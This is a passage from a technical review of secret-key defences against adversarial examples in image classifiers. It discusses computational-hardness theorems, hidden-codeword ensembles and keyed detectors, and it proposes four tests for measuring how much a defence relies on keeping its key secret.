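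AprilPyone and Kiya describe one arrangement that would block direct queries. Each user of a vision service supplies the key along with the image, rather than the provider storing it, as in a self-driving car. An outsider without the key gets useless answers, even with a stolen copy of the model. This is an advantage over a private model, but the protection fails if outsiders can get a key-holder to submit images for them. For example, if a photo-sharing site screens uploads with such a service, an attacker could upload altered photographs and see which ones the site accepts.

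*SPRINT* (2025), which describes a keyed method for identifying which image generator produced a picture, is more explicit about what its security depends on. The attacker is allowed to build surrogate detectors with guessed secrets, but the paper counts any optimisation against the true keyed detector as a compromise of the secret. It also states that leaking a global secret compromises the whole system. The security claim is coherent, but it holds only if the user keeps the detector secret.

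The reply to the sceptic therefore holds only for a design that still resists attack after its weights leak. Block-wise shuffling does not resist such attacks, and sign flipping has not been tested against PBA. LINAC partly resists them, which makes it the best evidence that a key can add protection to a model that is already private.

### Adversarial examples that are too hard to find

LINAC's dependence on computing time raises the question of whether a classifier can have adversarial examples that no practical attacker can find. Encryption with a short key works this way, since an attacker could break it by trying every key but doesn't have the time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that this kind of protection is also possible for some classification tasks.

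Their main construction starts with any classifier h that is accurate but has adversarial examples. It then changes the task with digital signatures, which let one person sign a message with a private key and anyone else check the signature with a public key:

1. An honest source draws a new pair of signature keys for each input x.
2. The source signs x and attaches the signature and the public key. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so that a reader can recover it even if many of its bits have changed.
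3. The new classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier returns h(x). Otherwise, it reports tampering.

An attacker who alters x needs a valid signature for the altered version, and no one can produce one efficiently without the private key. Attaching a different public key doesn't help, because the error-correcting code restores the original key unless the attacker changes more bits than the budget allows.

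Garg and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that attackers limited to polynomial time succeed at most negligibly more often than h makes mistakes without an attack. Attackers with unlimited time can search for a valid signature, so they do at least as well as they would against h alone if their budget is larger by the length of one signature. Suppose that changing 10 bits fools h, a signature has 500 bits, and the code can repair 1,000 errors. If an attacker can change up to 600 bits, adversarial examples exist, but finding one would require forging a signature.

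The theorem needs several conditions that image classifiers don't meet:

- Short signatures exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.
- The budget counts changed bits, whereas the usual image attacks change nearly every pixel slightly.
- The classifier may refuse to answer.
- Every input arrives with a signature from an honest source.

Theorem 14 uses a two-label task in which the classifier cannot refuse to answer. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry an invalid one. An attacker must forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, and must spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which exceeds the perturbation budget. The classifier makes no mistakes against polynomial-time attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computing time can make it wrong at least half the time. Because the task consists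 of checking signatures, it is even less like ordinary image recognition.

The classifier in these constructions holds no secret, and the attacker may query it freely. Only the source of each input has a signing key. Keyed image defences instead leave inputs unsigned and hide a secret in the classifier. The theorems support the idea that limits on an attacker's computing power can protect a classifier, and Rusu and colleagues cite the work for that purpose. The theorems don't show that a secret shuffle or a secret seed provides such protection. A camera could sign its photographs, but it would also sign a photograph of an altered road sign. Garg and colleagues leave natural tasks such as image classification as an open question.

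They also proved a converse, Theorem 18. If a learning method resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and sampling the data and checking distances are both easy, then it is possible to efficiently generate logical puzzles that nearly always have solutions, but no efficient algorithm can find them. Proving this kind of security therefore requires proving or assuming that some problem is hard. The designers of the keyed image defences haven't identified a hard problem that every attacker would have to solve.

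*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a negative result for inputs whose n parts are independent of one another. If a classifier starts with a constant error rate, a polynomial-time attack can make it wrong on nearly every input by changing roughly √n parts, or on the order of 100 parts out of 10,000. The attack only queries the classifier and the true labelling rule and draws sample inputs, so a secret key inside the classifier would not stop it. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this theorem doesn't settle whether a key can protect image classifiers either. It also doesn't cover Garg and colleagues' signed inputs, because each signature depends on the data it signs.

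### A guarantee based on hidden labels

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, put the secret in the classifier itself. Their system hides how it groups the classes during training and leaves the images unchanged:

1. Assign each of the N classes +1 or −1 at random, and train a network to tell the two groups apart. One network might have to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else.
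2. Repeat this M times with new random groups. Each class now has a secret codeword, the list of its M signs.
3. Run a new image through all M networks and compare their answers with the codewords.
4. Return the class with the nearest codeword if fewer than a fraction r of the signs disagree. Otherwise, abstain.

The attacker knows the training data and the method but not the codewords, and sees only the final answer. An attack succeeds if the system returns a wrong class, and an abstention counts as a successful defence.

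The guarantee rests on Assumption 1, which is about a single network. It concerns an image of class y, a target class t, and a random grouping that puts y and t on opposite sides. A permitted change to the image may flip the network's answer for many such groupings, but not for nearly all of them: for any constant c > 0, the probability that it flips the answer is at most 1 − 1/N^c once the number of classes N is large enough.

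Let δ now stand for the chance that the change fails to flip one network. Two random codewords differ in about half their signs, and the attacker has to flip the networks at those positions. The answers will therefore disagree with the target's codeword in at least a fraction δ/2 of positions on average, but the attack succeeds only if they disagree in fewer than r. If r is below δ/2, a standard bound on sums of independent events (Hoeffding's inequality) gives

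chance of success ≤ exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

for one target class. With 500 networks and r = 0.1, this is about 0.00005 if δ = 0.4, but 8% if δ = 0.3 and 54% if δ = 0.25. At δ = 0.2 the guarantee disappears. Raising r to tolerate more ordinary mistakes also weakens it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't combine well with adversarial training, which makes the individual networks less accurate.

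Their Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to an attacker who sends queries, if the attacker chooses all of them before seeing any answers. Square Attack and HopSkipJump choose each query based on earlier answers, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The proof also seems to understate how much a query can reveal. It bounds the chance that any one network decides the system's answer by counting sign patterns as if all were equally likely, which gives about 10⁻⁸⁰ per query with the numbers above and ten classes. But an attacker could blend two images until about a tenth of the networks disagree with the first image's codeword. The number of disagreeing networks would then be exactly at the threshold about 6% of the time, and a single network could decide the answer. The attacker would still learn little about any of the 500 networks from one answer, so a weaker guarantee may hold for a small number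 of queries.

CIFAR-10 doesn't fully meet Assumption 1. Shi and colleagues trained 40 random two-group networks and attacked them with examples made on an ordinary ten-class network. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, where the attack fell well short of flipping every network's output. But many images were vulnerable when the target was "frog". Shi and colleagues suspect that frogs look so distinctive that the networks learn to detect them separately, whatever the grouping. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can choose frog as the target.

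The test was also too weak to support an assumption about every possible change, because nobody had optimised the examples against the random groupings. Once the two classes of interest are on opposite sides, the other eight classes in CIFAR-10 allow only 2⁸ = 256 groupings. An attacker could train a network for each grouping and run EOT over all 256, or over a sample of a few dozen. With 1,000 classes there are far too many groupings to train a network for each, but sampling would still work if the networks had enough in common. Shi and colleagues did test adaptive queries, training a substitute over ten rounds, but the substitute was a small fully connected network and the final attack was FGSM.

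### A public model and a private string

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the 2026 revision of Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), combines secrets and computing limits in one framework. The defender publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, but keeps secret a string that the rule uses. The attacker may send any inputs, not only slightly altered ones. The defence works if the classifier labels most of these inputs correctly, or if the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

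They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of two things: a defence of size about S, measured in elementary operations, that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or a "transferable attack" of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S. The result refines *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), whose theorem included a third possibility, a hidden watermark in the model.

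In the proof, the defender tosses a private coin to choose between two checks. One uses a strong hidden detector, and the other tests whether that detector's label differs from the published classifier's. A small secret thus protects a public model, as keyed defences are meant to do. But the guarantee is far from practical, because a defender who performs 10¹⁸ operations is protected only from attackers who perform far fewer than 10⁹, roughly the number needed to run one image through an ordinary network once. At one setting, the guarantee is that the error under attack stays near 25% or that the flag rates differ by 0.00005.

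Gluch and colleagues also built a task on which a secret key would not help. Each natural input contains a label in both plain and encrypted form, and the defender learns to read the plain one. The attacker sends inputs in which the plain label is random and the encrypted label is correct. No defender within the size limit can decrypt the label or notice the mismatch, even with a secret transformation of the input. Nobody has shown whether recognising photographs is a task of this kind.

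### Four tests

A keyed defence can score well because it masks gradients, because the attacker lacks the key, or because the classifier really has fewer adversarial examples. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Masked gradients | Secret key | Fewer adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the key | Ordinary gradient attacks still fail, but BPDA or a query attack works | Gradient attacks work | Every attack struggles |
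| Train a bypass | The attack works | The attack works only if the bypass can stand in for the secret step | The attack struggles |
| Transfer to the defended system and an unkeyed control | Little difference | The keyed system does better | The defended system does better |
| Query the real system | The attack works | The attack works | The attack struggles |

To measure how much a defence depends on its secret key, the tester gives the attacker the key as well as the weights and runs the strongest available attack. Any accuracy that remains doesn't depend on secrecy. Secrecy contributes at most the difference between this accuracy and the accuracy with the key hidden. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for randomised defences, in which the tester fixes the random value and confirms that attacks then succeed. The tester still has to work around masked gradients, which will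 otherwise look like real robustness.

This test would also suit the detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), which rounds every pixel to a neighbouring prime number. With two decimal places, a secret bit decides whether 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. With four, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so the secret moves a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. An attacker who guesses the bits therefore works with almost the same image as the detector. The paper's guarantee that sufficiently small changes vanish in the rounding holds for either value of the bit. Secrecy probably contributes little, and disclosing the bits would show how much.

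The tester uses PBA to train a bypass, then tries the resulting adversarial examples on the real system. A failed attack with one small bypass is weak evidence of robustness, so the tester should also try larger ones and some built like the secret step. Running the same code on block-wise shuffling, which PBA is known to break, would catch faulty implementations of the attack. If the design also hides some layers, the tester should repeat the test with those layers disclosed.

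The tester trains an unkeyed control, which is a network with the same architecture, data and training time but no key, and tries the same transferred examples on it and on the keyed system. An ensemble of nine keyed networks needs a control with nine unkeyed ones. Carlini and colleagues advise making the examples on a model as similar to the target as possible and choosing ones that that model misclassifies with high confidence. The early tests of shuffling and sign flipping used low-confidence examples, which made the key look effective. The tester should also report how many originally correct answers become wrong in each system, since a key that lowers ordinary accuracy leaves fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

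The attack must run against the deployed system with its true key. Running Square Attack on a surrogate and submitting the finished images instead tests whether adversarial examples transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only labels. If the system also makes random choices, the attacker should average its answers over repeated queries. If enough queries reduce accuracy to the level reached with the key disclosed, the key has only increased the effort the attack requires. The useful figures are then the number of queries per successful example and any query limit the provider can realistically enforce.
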